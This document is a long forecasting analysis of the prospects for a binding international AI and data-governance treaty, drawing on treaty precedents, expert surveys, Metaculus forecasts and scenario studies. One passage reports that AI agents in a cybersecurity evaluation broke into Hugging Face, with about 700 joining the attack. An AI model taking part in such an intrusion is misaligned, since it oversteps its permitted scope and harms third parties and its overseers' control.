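A government can still control the companies on its territory if it wants to, as American chip controls show, but its willingness can change with an election. In January 2025 the Biden administration also restricted exports of the trained parameters of some advanced models. The Trump administration declined to enforce that rule and moved to rescind it. By mid-2026 the same administration, worried about cybersecurity, had arranged for the government to check advanced models before release, though companies take part voluntarily and the tests are secret.

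Companies block treaties mainly by influencing their home governments, as Marconi's American company did in the Senate. In earlier cases, that influence weakened once staying outside a treaty threatened their business, or once they had a substitute to sell. Data companies already have one reason to want common rules, because differing national laws make compliance harder for multinationals, as Kuzio and colleagues note. They are more likely to support a treaty on data-transfer contracts than one that limits the models they can build.

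### Verification

How hard it is to check compliance depends on what a treaty limits. The Trump–Xi understanding that humans should take part in major military decisions would be among the hardest to check. Someone who observes a drone strike cannot tell whether an officer considered the target carefully or just approved a machine's recommendation.

Governments have not agreed on what to check. Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on especially cruel or indiscriminate weapons, began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014. An expert group has met every year since 2017, but disputes over the meaning of "lethal autonomous weapon system" and "meaningful human control" have delayed its work. Chesterman adds that the states most able to deploy such weapons have tended to be the least willing to accept limits, even non-binding ones.

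Large amounts of computing power are easier to observe. The new US rule will require chip suppliers to find out which companies a data centre serves and how much computing power each one gets. Inspectors would need similar records to enforce a limit on training large models. But the suppliers will be accountable to the US government, and China would probably insist on a body that it helped to run.

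AI may also make checking compliance cheaper. Maas discusses its use in monitoring compliance with arms control, human rights and environmental law. Each government would then have to trust the monitoring software, and governments could dispute that too. Weak verification barely affects level 3, which requires no inspection, but it is a serious problem for level 5.

### Treaties are slow and AI is fast

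The European Commission proposed the EU's AI law in 2021. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and legislators hurried to add rules for similar systems before adopting the law in 2024. The EU has a parliament and can bind its members, whereas treaty negotiators have to wait for each government's consent.

Political priorities also change during negotiations. After the 2023 summit in Britain, several governments set up AI safety institutes. By 2025 Britain and the US had renamed theirs, and that year's summit was about AI "action" instead of safety. According to Chesterman, many attendees thought it was more like a trade show.

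Waiting to regulate a technology has both advantages and disadvantages. In 1980, David Collingridge described the dilemma that regulators can easily change a technology while it is new, but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it is hard to change. The telegraph and ozone agreements eased this dilemma by letting members update the details later. Maas recommends regulating what AI systems can do instead of banning particular techniques, because many techniques have both legitimate and harmful uses, and others don't correspond to any clear harm.

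A narrow treaty would also take less time. Chesterman thinks the main things missing are firm limits on AI that people cannot control or contain, and rules that make every AI system's actions traceable to a person, company or state. In his view, existing human rights and product liability law could cover many other harms.

Over the next twenty years, rapid change in AI is more likely to make a treaty outdated than to prevent one. Diplomats took about twenty years to negotiate the ban on chemical weapons. A data treaty that enters into force in 2040 would still satisfy level 3 even if its rules were suited to the technology of 2032.

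### Who benefits

The UN counted seven leading international initiatives on AI governance in 2024 and found that only the G7 members belonged to all of them. At least 100 states belonged to none. A government that had no part in writing the rules may see them as protecting the countries that did. Kuzio and colleagues warn more generally that global institutions fragment when emerging powers join without gaining real influence.

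The US chip rule gives some middle-sized countries a new grievance. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because the US fears that buyers there will pass them on. Morrison Foerster notes an exemption for qualifying buyers with American headquarters, so an American-owned data centre in Brazil may get chips more easily than a Brazilian-owned one. Brazil has already joined the World AI Cooperation Organization, and this treatment gives it more reason to seek equipment from China.

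Poorer states accepted the ozone and nuclear treaties in return for money, technology and extra time to comply. A more direct precedent for data is the Nagoya Protocol of 2010, under which companies that use a country's plants, animals or microbes for research share the benefits with that country. A poor country whose hospital records help to train a medical AI could claim a share of the benefits on much the same grounds. The protocol took effect in 2014, and China and the EU have joined, but the US has not. Disputes over benefits are therefore a fairly weak obstacle to level 3 but a larger one to level 4, because the US may object to the share that other countries ask for.

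### Does change on this scale need a crisis?

Chesterman argues that major change in global institutions "requires crisis". He points out that the League of Nations followed the First World War, the UN followed the Second, and the IAEA followed the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He also traces the modern taboo against chemical weapons to the gas attacks of the First World War. He accepts that governments acted quickly on ozone, but notes that action on climate change has remained difficult despite fairly clear scientific agreement. He thinks AI moves fast, and that there is neither agreement about the problem nor much willingness to cooperate on it.

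The negotiations described in earlier sections allow a rough test.

| | Treaty followed | Talks failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Related crisis in the years before** | Aviation (1919 and 1944), nuclear weapons (1968), ozone (1987), chemical weapons (1993) | Atomic energy (1946) |
| **No such crisis** | Telegraph (1865), radio (1906), biological weapons (1972), data protection (1981) | Aviation (1910), biological inspections (2001), cloning (2005) |

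Talks succeeded in five of six cases with a crisis and in four of seven without one. The gap depends on how broadly one defines a crisis. The nuclear treaty counts as a crisis case because the Cuban missile crisis happened six years earlier, and the chemical treaty because Iraq used poison gas in the 1980s. If both count as cases without a crisis, the rates become three of four and six of nine, which are nearly equal.

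The claim that change requires a crisis is therefore too strong for most treaties. It fits the League and the UN better, because they reordered world politics as a whole. Chesterman also links some treaties and institutions to crises that happened long before them. The IAEA opened twelve years after Hiroshima, and the treaty banning chemical weapons came 78 years after the first large gas attack at Ypres. With gaps that long, almost any treaty can be linked to some earlier crisis.

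An incident in July 2026 is a small test of how governments respond to a warning. OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, August 2026) found that about 700 agents had joined the attack.

The US–China incident channel, agreed two months later, is the international step that most resembles a response to the break-in. It is meant for such events, since Bessent said each side should be able to warn the other promptly of serious incidents involving its own models. The agreement also followed weeks of growing calls from politicians and technology figures for stricter regulation. However, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), which announced the channel, gives no reason for it, and the two governments were already discussing AI in their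 trade talks. The break-in may have hastened the agreement, but the timing alone does not show that it did.

California responded more definitely by suing OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, November 2026). Both OpenAI and Hugging Face are based in the US, so other governments had little direct grievance.

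A worse incident that crossed borders would put more pressure on governments, but they might respond by blaming one another. If a Chinese system shut down an American hospital network, Washington might demand a treaty or just tighten its chip export controls. Chesterman notes that many governments fear autonomous weapons but have quietly tolerated Ukraine's use of them because they sympathise with its defence against Russia.

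### How agreement could come quickly

The main obstacle to level 4 could weaken quickly if the US and China reached a deal. In August 1967, the US and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, even though they were in an arms race and the Soviet Union was arming the government the US was fighting in Vietnam. The treaty opened for signature less than a year later and took effect in 1970. A US–China text on AI accidents or nuclear command could spread in the same way, and Chesterman notes that limits on AI in nuclear command seem to be gaining support.

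Shared danger could push the two governments towards such a text, but only if each fears its own systems as well as its rival's. In the earlier example, the risk of an accident rose equally whichever state pressed ahead. But in November Bessent argued that an American lead was the best defence against Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A government that mainly fears its rival's systems has a reason to develop its own faster.

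Trade is a gentler incentive to cooperate. The two countries have a framework for cutting tariffs on about $30 billion of goods and a trade truce that runs until 10 January 2027. George Chen, a consultant whom Ng interviewed, thought progress on easy subjects such as farm goods could build trust, but that AI and chip controls would be much harder. Trade gains are more likely to lead to an agreement on data certificates, which would save companies money in every market, than to one on military AI.

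Rapid progress in AI could help or hinder a global system. It could make the dangers harder to dismiss, as the American checks on new models suggest, and provide better tools for verification. But it also raises the reward for getting ahead. In the restraint example, suppose pressing ahead alone is worth 6 points instead of 4. With inspectors who catch 60% of violators, the penalty needed to restrain both states rises from about 1.7 points to 5. Without a treaty, fear of the accident would restrain both states only if each one's pressing ahead added more than a 6% chance of it, up from 2%.

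The U.S. government currently seems to put more weight on keeping its lead in AI than on avoiding an accident. Trump agreed to the incident channel in September but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. His term ends in January 2029, almost eighteen years before the forecast period ends, and a later president who feared an accident more or valued the lead less could choose differently.

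## What experts, forecasting crowds and scenario studies predict

Most foreign policy experts in a large 2026 survey expected AI governance to be fragmented in 2035. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus have put the chance that the US and China will both belong to an AI treaty by then at about one in four. Scenario studies look as far ahead as 2050 and pay more attention to data, but they describe several possible futures without identifying the most likely one. None of these exercises used the five outcome levels, so a forecaster has to work out which level each result is relevant to.

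### The Council on Foreign Relations survey

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, collected 362 survey responses between 30 April and 16 June 2026. Respondents answered the main question on governance by moving a slider. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports the answers as a coherence score from 0, where each major country runs its own competing framework, to 100, where all major countries follow common rules with ways to enforce them. More than 80% of respondents expected a score below 50 in 2035, and 52% expected one below 30. The mean was 32 and the median 29.

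The same people disagreed about the technology. Of them, 54% expected that by 2035 dozens of states and other actors would be able to build the most advanced AI, while 46% expected that only two or three would. Most people in both groups were pessimistic about governance, and this would be true even if everyone who was hopeful about it belonged to the smaller group.

CFR also asked which events would change the outlook. More than 70% of respondents thought a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent, and only 9% thought it would make little difference. Fifty-three percent thought a conflict between the US and China would fragment governance. Forty-four percent thought protests against AI would make governance more coherent, while 35% thought they would change little.

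More than 70% also said that a binding international treaty would make governance more coherent. That sounds true by definition, so it is surprising that up to 30% did not agree. They may have pictured a treaty that only one bloc joins or that nobody enforces.

When CFR asked what was most likely to lead to a binding agreement among many states, the largest group of respondents chose a deal between the US and China. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came about in a similar way, through a deal between the US and the Soviet Union.

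More than 70% of respondents to the CFR survey expected an accident to help if one happened. *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, by Brandt and Segal, makes a stronger claim than the full results support, that more than 70% called an accident the most likely trigger for change. A respondent could expect an accident to help and still think a serious one unlikely, or expect a deal between Washington and Beijing to come first.

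CFR emailed the survey to its own members and a global network of foreign policy institutes, and did not aim for a representative sample. Of the 232 respondents who gave some personal details, 84% lived in North America. Only 3%, or about seven people, lived in East Asia and the Pacific, so the survey provides very little evidence of how experts in China see a treaty that their country would have to join.

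The respondents were also fairly old. Of those who gave an age, 41% were 65 or over and another 28% were between 50 and 64. Age clearly mattered for the question about technology, where 61% of people aged 35 to 49 expected a few actors to keep control of the most advanced AI, against 32% of those aged 65 and over. It may have influenced the answers on governance too. More respondents rated themselves familiar or deeply familiar with international relations (73%) than with technical developments in AI (39%), and knowledge of international relations is probably more useful for predicting a treaty.

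### Why a score of 29 is not a 29% chance

The slider score combines how much coherence respondents expect with how sure they are, and nobody can separate the two afterwards. A respondent who is certain that the world of 2035 will have a few weak common rules and many national ones could reasonably set the slider at 29. So could a respondent who thinks there is a 29% chance of full coherence and a 71% chance of complete fragmentation, although the first respondent gives full coherence no chance.

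The Forecasting Research Institute corrected a similar mistake in 2025. It had asked the AI experts on its LEAP panel what share of the panel would say in 2030 that a "rapid" scenario best matched the state of AI. The average answer was 23%, which the institute's report presented as the probability of rapid progress. Readers objected, according to the comments on *Introducing LEAP*, and the institute restored the original question's wording. A later round of the panel asked when a major government will restrict the release of an AI model, according to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Answers to that question can be scored because such a restriction either happens by a given date or does not.

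CFR's description of full coherence is close to level 5, since it includes both the major powers and enforcement. The survey is therefore reasonable evidence that experts do not expect level 5 by 2035, and somewhat weaker evidence against level 4. It provides almost no evidence about level 3, because a respondent could correctly call the world highly fragmented even if the Council of Europe's AI treaty had 20 parties in 2035, as long as the US and China each pursued their own approach. The forecast period also extends eleven years past 2035.

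### What the Metaculus crowd expects

Metaculus users have given probabilities on two similar questions. The first, *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024), opened in March 2024 and is about whether both states will belong to a treaty that "controls or monitors AI development". The second, *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*, is about whether both will have signed one.

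| Question | Date of the forecast | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are parties | October 2024 | 20% | 30% | 37% |
| Both are parties | July 2025 | 19% | 30% | 40% |
| Both are parties | August–October 2025 | 16% | 25% | – |
| Both have signed | January 2025 | 35% | 59% | 71% |
| Both have signed | August–October 2025 | 26% | 40% | 50% |

The latest figures, from Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*, are more than a year old. They predate the September 2026 agreement on a channel for AI incidents and the launch of the US-China AI dialogue, which the Treasury Secretary announced in November, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Those events would justify a slightly higher estimate, but President Trump's rejection in Shenzhen of global AI rules is a reason to lower it.

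Part of the gap between the two questions is reasonable, because signing is easier than ratifying. In September 1996, the US and China both signed the treaty banning all nuclear tests, and neither has ratified it. The late-2025 figures give a 25% chance that both states are parties by 2035 and a 40% chance that both have signed, a ratio of about five-eighths. At the start of 2025 the ratio was about a half, and neither country's ratification process had changed enough to explain the difference.

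A better explanation is that very few people took part. The question on signing had 19 forecasters in January 2025 and 26 by the autumn, while the one on being parties had 22. Over those months the estimate for signing by 2040 fell from 71% to 50%. Metaculus uses a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts, so a few new or revised answers can move it a long way. The fall may therefore reflect a real change of mind among the early forecasters, or just a change in who had answered recently.

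Forecasts from smaller crowds are even more fragile. In a Metaculus contest on conditional forecasts, 11 people estimated the chance of a US–China AI treaty. Their median forecast was 1% if the US banned TikTok or forced its sale, and 5% if it did neither. The median of 11 forecasts is the sixth highest, so one or two people can produce most of a difference like that.

Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. In Metaculus' *Will the United States sign a Treaty on the Prohibition of Lethal* (2021), 48 forecasters gave a 5% chance that the US would sign a ban on autonomous weapons before 2031, far below the 26% chance that both the US and China would sign an AI treaty by 2030. Both figures can be sensible, because "any" treaty that "controls or monitors" AI development covers many more possibilities than a ban on one kind of weapon. A formal agreement to exchange reports on new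 models might count as monitoring, so the high figures for signing may partly reflect the chance of quite modest treaties.

The July 2025 forecasts of 19%, 30% and 40% imply a hazard rate of about 4.6% a year until the start of 2030 and about 3% a year after that. One would expect the rate to rise instead, since no government had started drafting such a treaty in 2025 and ratification takes years. The forecasters may have thought that the next few years would decide how the great powers deal with AI. They may also have raised their estimates too little for longer periods, as Tetlock and colleagues found most of their own forecasters did.

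Metaculus has so far been able to score only the easiest part of either question. In October 2024 the crowd gave a 1% chance that both states would be parties by 2025. They were not, but that correct forecast is no evidence that the crowd can predict 2040.

Neither Metaculus question matches level 4. A treaty between the US and China alone would count on Metaculus but not here, which makes the Metaculus figures too high for level 4. But a treaty on data-transfer certificates could reach level 4 without controlling or monitoring AI development, and Metaculus would not count it. The question about being parties to a treaty is a much better guide than the other, because level 4 requires a treaty in force.

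### What scenarios are for

A scenario is a story about a possible future that people use to test their plans. Suppose a retailer with customers in the EU, the US and China would spend $30 million on three separate databases, whatever happens to the law. One shared database would cost $10 million if the three powers' rules converge and $80 million if they diverge, because the company would have to take it apart. With a scenario for each outcome, managers can see that the shared database is a gamble, and they might think of a cheaper design that they could split later.

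On these figures, the shared database is cheaper on average only if the chance of convergence is above about 71%. The scenarios don't provide that probability, so the managers need another source for it to decide whether to take the risk.

Scenario authors usually avoid giving probabilities because many readers who learned that one story had a 60% chance would prepare for that one and ignore the rest. Each story is also so detailed that it has almost no chance of coming true exactly. Atlantic Council's *Three worlds in 2035* accepts that the world might only "vaguely resemble" one of its stories and treats that as beside the point. In Digital Watch's *Open Forum #78 Shaping the Future with Multistakeholder Foresight* (2025), Julia Pohle, who led work for a German ministry on internet governance in 2040, likewise said the aim was to help people prepare for disruption.

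Planners can revise scenarios when the facts change, which suits a subject like AI. In 2023, the British government's science office wrote a set of AI scenarios for 2030, which it published in April 2025 and updated in June 2026 (Government Office for Science, *AI Scenarios 2030*, 2026). Such revision is sensible planning, but forecasters who change their predictions before the deadline cannot claim credit for the original ones.

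### Data in 2050 and AI in 2045

The most relevant scenarios for data are the four in *The Future of Data Governance*, from UN Global Pulse, the UN Secretary-General's innovation lab. Its staff began with interviews and a survey in August 2022, then asked more than 200 experts which forces mattered most and were hardest to predict. The four scenarios combine different answers to two questions, whether individuals or companies control data and whether AI stays within human understanding. More than 30 futurists tested the scenarios at a workshop in Dubai that October.

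| Scenario for 2050 | Who controls data | Do people understand and control AI? | What happens to institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Techno-utilitarianism | A few AI companies | No | Global bodies and governments become largely irrelevant |
| Riding the waves | Citizens who can afford to | No | Many countries let citizens vote directly on policy |
| Enhanced lives | Individuals | Yes | States and global institutions adopt new forms of governance |
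| The devil's bargain | Technology companies | Yes | Global institutions dissolve |

Global institutions clearly work well in only one of the four stories, "Enhanced lives". This does not imply a one-in-four chance of success, because the method always produces four stories by combining two questions with two answers each. UN Global Pulse's *Highlighting the Cost of Inaction* also describes the project as focusing on what would happen if governments failed to act, a purpose that favoured pessimistic stories.

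The choice between individuals and companies leaves out governments, which matter most to this forecast. In current disputes, the party claiming control is usually a government, which may require data to be stored locally, block transfers to a rival country or read foreigners' records. A world in which three powerful governments controlled most data would not fit neatly into any of the four scenarios.

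A paper in the journal *AI & Society*, *Four visions on the future of global governance, AI, and climate change*, comes closer to the question of a global system, and its horizon of 2045 is almost the same as this forecast's. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a software vendor's summary, the paper pairs four kinds of world order with different paths for AI and the climate:

- Companies and other powerful groups dominate, nobody restrains AI, and emissions stay high.
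- States cooperate loosely through shared norms, and they hold AI back.
- States cooperate through formal rules and institutions while AI advances rapidly.
- A world state controls AI and uses it intensively, partly to cut emissions.

The norms in the second world resemble level 2, and the formal rules in the third could amount to level 3 or 4. The world state goes well beyond level 5. In that story, crises caused by AI and autonomous weapons lead to a UN treaty banning such weapons in 2035. Most CFR respondents also thought a serious accident would make governance more coherent. In the story about companies, a firm called Neos grows from a bargain business into a security corporation, takes over parts of the US armed forces and sells places in enclosed, climate-controlled biospheres.

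Formal global rules exist in two of these four worlds, compared with one of the four from UN Global Pulse. Treating the counts as probabilities would give 50% from one study and 25% from the other. The counts differ because the studies had different starting points. The academics took their four orders from theories of international relations, so they were bound to include some with strong institutions.

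OECD (2024) sets out four scenarios based on how far global AI governance puts safety first and how far it spreads access: one ideal, one bad, and two in which governments achieve only half of what they want. For data, the UK government's *The Future of Citizen Data Systems* (2020) describes four worlds for 2030: "divergent data nationalism", "multipolarity", "deregulation" and "multilateralism".

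The British scenarios are specific enough to compare with events so far. "Data nationalism" included little technological innovation, which the progress of AI has already ruled out. "Multipolarity", in which the American, European and Chinese systems harden and the largest companies gain power, looks closest so far. It fits only partly, because the EU has approved data transfers to the US and to several of its partners.

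### Scenarios for 2027, checked early

Three scenarios for data governance in 2027 can be checked more fully. A working group at the Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi), a think tank in Berlin, published them in June 2017 in *Data Power Dynamics*. The report does not rank them or give probabilities, so the only fair test is how much of each has happened with a year to go.

"Towards De-Digitization" describes a future in which people in some parts of the world lose trust in technology and consider disconnecting from systems such as digital banking. Mostly the opposite has happened. India's UPI and Brazil's Pix, two instant payment systems, have brought hundreds of millions of people into digital payments since 2017. Some people have gone offline, as in the paper, but often because governments cut them off rather than by choice. Tanzania, for example, restricted internet access for five days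 around its election in October 2025, according to Eco-Business' *AI, bans and facial scans*.

"Rise of the Digital Nation" describes a scenario in which cheap and nearly universal internet access spreads faster than people's understanding of their data, which lets the companies providing access exploit them. Roughly a quarter of the world's people were still offline in 2025, but the prediction about exploitation came true within a year. In March 2018 journalists revealed that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of up to 87 million Facebook users, most of whom knew nothing about it. However, Facebook exploited its position as a platform more than as a provider of internet access.

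"Data Harmonization" is the closest of the three scenarios to a global system. In it, the world becomes more interoperable, and technology drives world politics and changes global governance. The part about technology and politics has held up well, as the 2026 speeches at the UN and the meetings between Trump and Xi show. The part about interoperability is at best partly true, since dozens more countries have passed similar privacy laws but restrictions on moving data have also multiplied. UNCTAD, which supports the UN working group on data governance, describes the group's approach as small, workable steps instead of a single rulebook.

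So each story was partly right, and none was clearly right or wrong, partly because the wording is vague. A story that only requires people in "some parts of the world" to "consider" giving up digital banking can hardly turn out wrong. The executive summary also does not mention AI, which has since become the main reason governments discuss data at the highest level.

Dated events are much easier to check. In a scenario from the same programme (Robert Bosch Stiftung, 2019), China leaves the International Monetary Fund in 2022 after a long dispute with the US. The scenario was right about the rivalry, but China did not leave. This may be a useful warning, because rivals often stay in the same organisations for decades to keep their influence.

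A later scenario from Global Governance Futures, the programme behind both of these, describes a 2035 with no rules for the global exchange of data. That looks very unlikely, because trade agreements such as the CPTPP already contain binding rules on data flows. For it to come true, their members would have to repeal or abandon those rules within nine years.

### Do these predictions confirm one another?

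The CFR survey and the Metaculus forecasts both suggest that the US and China probably will not share a binding AI treaty in 2035. The similarity between CFR's median of 29 and Metaculus's 25% to 30% is a coincidence, because CFR's figure is a position on a scale of coherence rather than a probability. CFR's median would have been different if the ends of its slider had been labelled differently.

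A research team at the Spanish business school Esade described four futures for global governance in 2035 and thought current trends pointed to a "regressive" one. But scenario studies often assume what a forecaster wants to test. All four scenarios for 2040 in Blavatnik School of Government (2026) assume that the US and China will keep competing, so they are not evidence that the competition will last.

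*Excluded futures* describes a general bias towards continuity in scenario assessments. It contrasts "conventional worlds", in which present values and economic patterns persist, with collapse into authoritarian rule and with deep social change. A similar bias could easily affect surveys and crowds. If US-China relations changed as sharply as US-Soviet relations did in the late 1980s, the experts, the crowd and most scenario authors would all be wrong.

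Shared assumptions also reduce what a forecaster can learn from a large number of people. When errors are independent, they tend to cancel out as more people answer. When everyone has read the same newspapers and histories, they don't. If N people's errors have an average correlation of r with one another, their average is as accurate as that of

N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

independent people. With 362 people and a correlation of 0.2, that comes to about five. With a correlation of 0.5, it comes to two. Nobody has measured the correlation among CFR's respondents, but most of them belong to the same organisation and live on the same continent.

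Some of the answers seem to rest on shared reasoning. CFR found that 43% of respondents expected a binding treaty to concentrate advanced AI in fewer hands, and Brandt and Segal suggest that these respondents were thinking of nuclear arms control. The 70% of experts who believe an accident would bring governments together are probably also drawing on history, and many of them may be repeating one reading of it. Chesterman draws the same lesson from past wars, although the negotiations compared earlier support it only weakly.

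The Metaculus forecasters are more independent of CFR's respondents than the scenario authors are of one another. They are mostly different people from the respondents, and the site scores them on a question with a definite outcome. But both groups know about the same failed treaties and the same US–China rivalry, so the crowd's estimate is only partly new information to a forecaster who has already used that evidence.

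## Calculating a probability from precedents and current evidence

Past negotiations suggest a roughly one-in-three chance that a binding agreement among most of the major powers takes effect within twenty years of the first talks. That figure comes from only 13 cases and depends on which cases are included, so a forecaster should understand how it is calculated before adjusting it for current evidence.

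### Thirteen cases, six of them unfinished

The start year in the table is when governments first took up the subject together. The end year is when an agreement binding most of the major powers of the time took effect.

| Case | Start | Agreement in force | Years waited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telegraph | 1849 | 1866 | 17 |
| Radio | 1903 | 1908 | 5 |
| Aviation | 1910 | 1947 | 37 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1946 | 1970 | 24 |
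| Biological weapons | 1969 | 1975 | 6 |
| Chemical weapons | 1972 | 1997 | 25 |
| Ozone | 1982 | 1989 | 7 |
| Data protection | 1980 | None | 46 so far |
| Biological inspections | 1995 | None | 31 so far |
| State conduct in cyberspace | 1998 | None | 28 so far |
| Human cloning | 2001 | None | 25 so far |
| Internet governance | 2003 | None | 23 so far |
| Autonomous weapons | 2014 | None | 12 so far |

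Some of these entries are judgement calls. Aviation ends in 1947 instead of 1922 because the US, Germany and the Soviet Union stayed out of the earlier convention. Data protection remains open because the US, China and Japan have not joined Convention 108.

The seven successes and six unfinished cases together cover 286 years of waiting, so agreements were reached at a rate of 2.4% a year. Counting only the successes would give seven agreements in 121 years, or 5.8% a year, because it leaves out the 165 years that the unfinished cases have gone without an agreement.

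Leaving out failures is a form of selection bias, and it affects research on international organisations too. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018), in *Death of international organizations*, points out that the many studies of why NATO survived the Cold War rarely compare it with alliances that dissolved. Unfinished cases cause a related problem. The organisations that have died lasted 23 years on average, but that is not the life expectancy of an organisation, because many others still exist and may last for centuries. Similarly, the average wait of 17 years among the seven successes is not the expected wait for a new negotiation.

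A simpler method is to count how many cases reached agreement within twenty years. This count excludes autonomous weapons because those talks are only 12 years old. Of the other 12 cases, four (telegraph, radio, biological weapons and ozone) reached agreement in time, or 33%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 14% to 61%.

The choice of cases could bias the yearly rate up or down, because people remember old successes and see recent failures in the news. None of the five cases that began after 1982 has produced an agreement, but the table omits the Minamata Convention on mercury, which took eight years from the start of official talks in 2009 and includes the US, China and the EU. It also omits money laundering, where governments relied on non-binding rules from 1989. The chemical weapons case could start in 1925, when states banned the use of poison gas, instead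 of 1972. Adding money laundering as an unfinished case and using the earlier chemical weapons date would cut the yearly rate from 2.4% to 1.9%.

### From a yearly rate to twenty years

If the hazard rate, or yearly chance, is p, the chance that an event happens at least once in T years is

1 − (1 − p)^T.

The term in brackets is the chance of getting through one year without the event, and raising it to the power T gives the chance of getting through all of them. Over twenty years:

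| Chance per year | Calculation | Chance over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 − 0.99^20 | 18% |
| 2.5% | 1 − 0.975^20 | 40% |
| 5% | 1 − 0.95^20 | 64% |

People often make mistakes when they work out the chance of an event over many years from its yearly chances. Tetlock and colleagues describe two tempting shortcuts. Adding the yearly chances overstates the total (twenty years at 5% would make the event certain), and averaging them understates it (the chance over twenty years would still be 5%).

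The rate of 2.4% from all 13 cases gives 39% over twenty years. The 5.8% from the successes alone would give 70%.

The formula assumes that p is the same every year, which is doubtful for treaties. A treaty that nobody has drafted can hardly take effect next year, so the chance should start low. It may jump after a war or an accident, and it may fall over time because governments settle the easy subjects first. Data protection has already gone without a global treaty for longer than any of the seven successes did.

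The cases are too few to show which of these effects is strongest. The rate was 2.5% a year in the first ten years of waiting, 1.1% in the second ten and 3.6% in the third. Those figures are based on three, one and two agreements, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

Uncertainty about the annual rate also matters because it lowers the estimate. If the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 4%, the average rate is 2.5%, but the chance over twenty years is the average of 18% and 56%, or 37%. This is slightly below the 40% in the table for a known rate of 2.5%. The gap grows as the possible rates move further apart.

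### Are states making fewer treaties?

States have concluded far fewer large treaties since about 2000. Pauwelyn, Wessel and Wouters (2014), in *When Structures Become Shackles*, counted the new multilateral treaties that states deposited with the UN Secretary-General. They found 34 to 37 in every decade from the 1950s to the 1990s, but only 20 in the 2000s.

The United Nations' *Multilateral Treaties Deposited with the Secretary-General* (2026) provides the data to continue the count to April 2026. A slightly different method, which counts every main entry but excludes protocols and amendments, gives 42 treaties from the 1990s, 26 from the 2000s, 14 from the 2010s and five from the 2020s so far. Old-fashioned agreements on goods such as coffee and sugar explain little of the fall, since without them the figures are 36, 22, 11 and five. The method misses some important agreements, including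 the Paris Agreement on climate change, which the UN lists under an earlier treaty.

The US has been joining fewer multilateral treaties too, which matters most for level 4. *An Empirical Look at U.S. Treaty Practice* (Buys, 2014) found that the US joined 105 in the 1990s and 62 in the 2000s, the fewest since the 1960s.

Researchers disagree about what the slowdown in treaty-making means. *Treaty Stasis* (Israel, 2014) suggests it may be a sign of success, because states that already have a working legal framework can manage with bilateral and non-binding deals. Pauwelyn and his co-authors found that governments had moved to informal rules and networks, and mostly did not even discuss a treaty on subjects such as the internet and finance. *An analysis of stagnation in multilateral law-making* (Kravik, 2021) accepts that some fields are saturated but mainly blames the great powers' inability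 to agree on new binding rules. Kravik notes that states have kept trying, which counts against the idea that they no longer want treaties.

Kravik's explanation fits the unfinished cases best, but one of his predictions now looks wrong. In 2019 the General Assembly opened talks on a cybercrime treaty by 79 votes to 60, with 33 abstentions, and Kravik thought the process was highly unlikely to attract many states beyond those that had voted for it. The Assembly adopted the treaty in 2024, and 96 countries have signed it. The UN committee vote on AI in November 2026 split almost the same way, 79 to 57, so it is weak evidence for a forecast.

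If the slowdown halved the yearly rate from 2.4% to 1.2%, the chance over twenty years would fall from 39% to 22%. Halving the rate probably overcorrects, because the recent failures in the table already reflect some of the slowdown. Around 30% seems reasonable for an agreement that includes most of the major powers.

### Organisations that die and treaties that do little

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that 218 (39%) of the 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005 no longer existed in 2015. An organisation counted as defunct if its members dissolved, merged or replaced it, or if it had been inactive for ten years. In 101 of the 218 cases, the organisation merged with another or passed its functions to a successor, so cooperation often continued under a new name.

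Organisations are most fragile when young. Forty-seven of the 561, or about 8%, died within ten years of their founding. Global organisations survived better than regional ones, and technical ones better than security ones. Death rates also rose with political upheaval. In the 1940s, 29% of existing organisations died, compared with 5% in the 1980s. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* finds that organisations become more likely to die as a larger share of their members leave, but that the departure of a dominant regional power is associated with survival, and many such powers later return.

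These collapses do not lower the estimates for levels 3 to 5, because an arrangement counts even if it doesn't last. They do lower the chance that one will exist in December 2046. For example, if there were a 35% chance of states creating an organisation in 2036, and an 8% chance of a new organisation collapsing in its first ten years, the chance that it would still exist in 2046 would be about 32%.

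A treaty can also survive without achieving anything. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) reviewed 224 studies of treaties' effects and combined the results of the 82 better ones. They found that treaties, except those on trade and finance, had mostly failed to produce their intended effects. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, report that enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only design choice that seemed to help treaties outside trade and finance. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference.

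The review is limited because researchers have studied many treaties poorly or not at all, and because comparing members with non-members will understate a treaty's effect if non-members follow its rules too. But the pattern is still useful for forecasting data governance. An agreement on data-transfer contracts would resemble a trade treaty, the kind with the best record, while a declaration of privacy rights with a monitoring committee would resemble the kinds with the worst. The forum may matter as well, since treaties negotiated through economic bodies such as the OECD and the WTO had measurable effects and those from UN agencies did not.

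How active an international body is can be an equally poor guide to its results. The UN Human Rights Council passed a record number of resolutions in 2023, after a decade in which human rights protection had worsened in nearly every region, according to The Global Observatory's *Participation in the Multilateral System Has Held Steady over the Past Decade* (2024).

### Updating on new evidence

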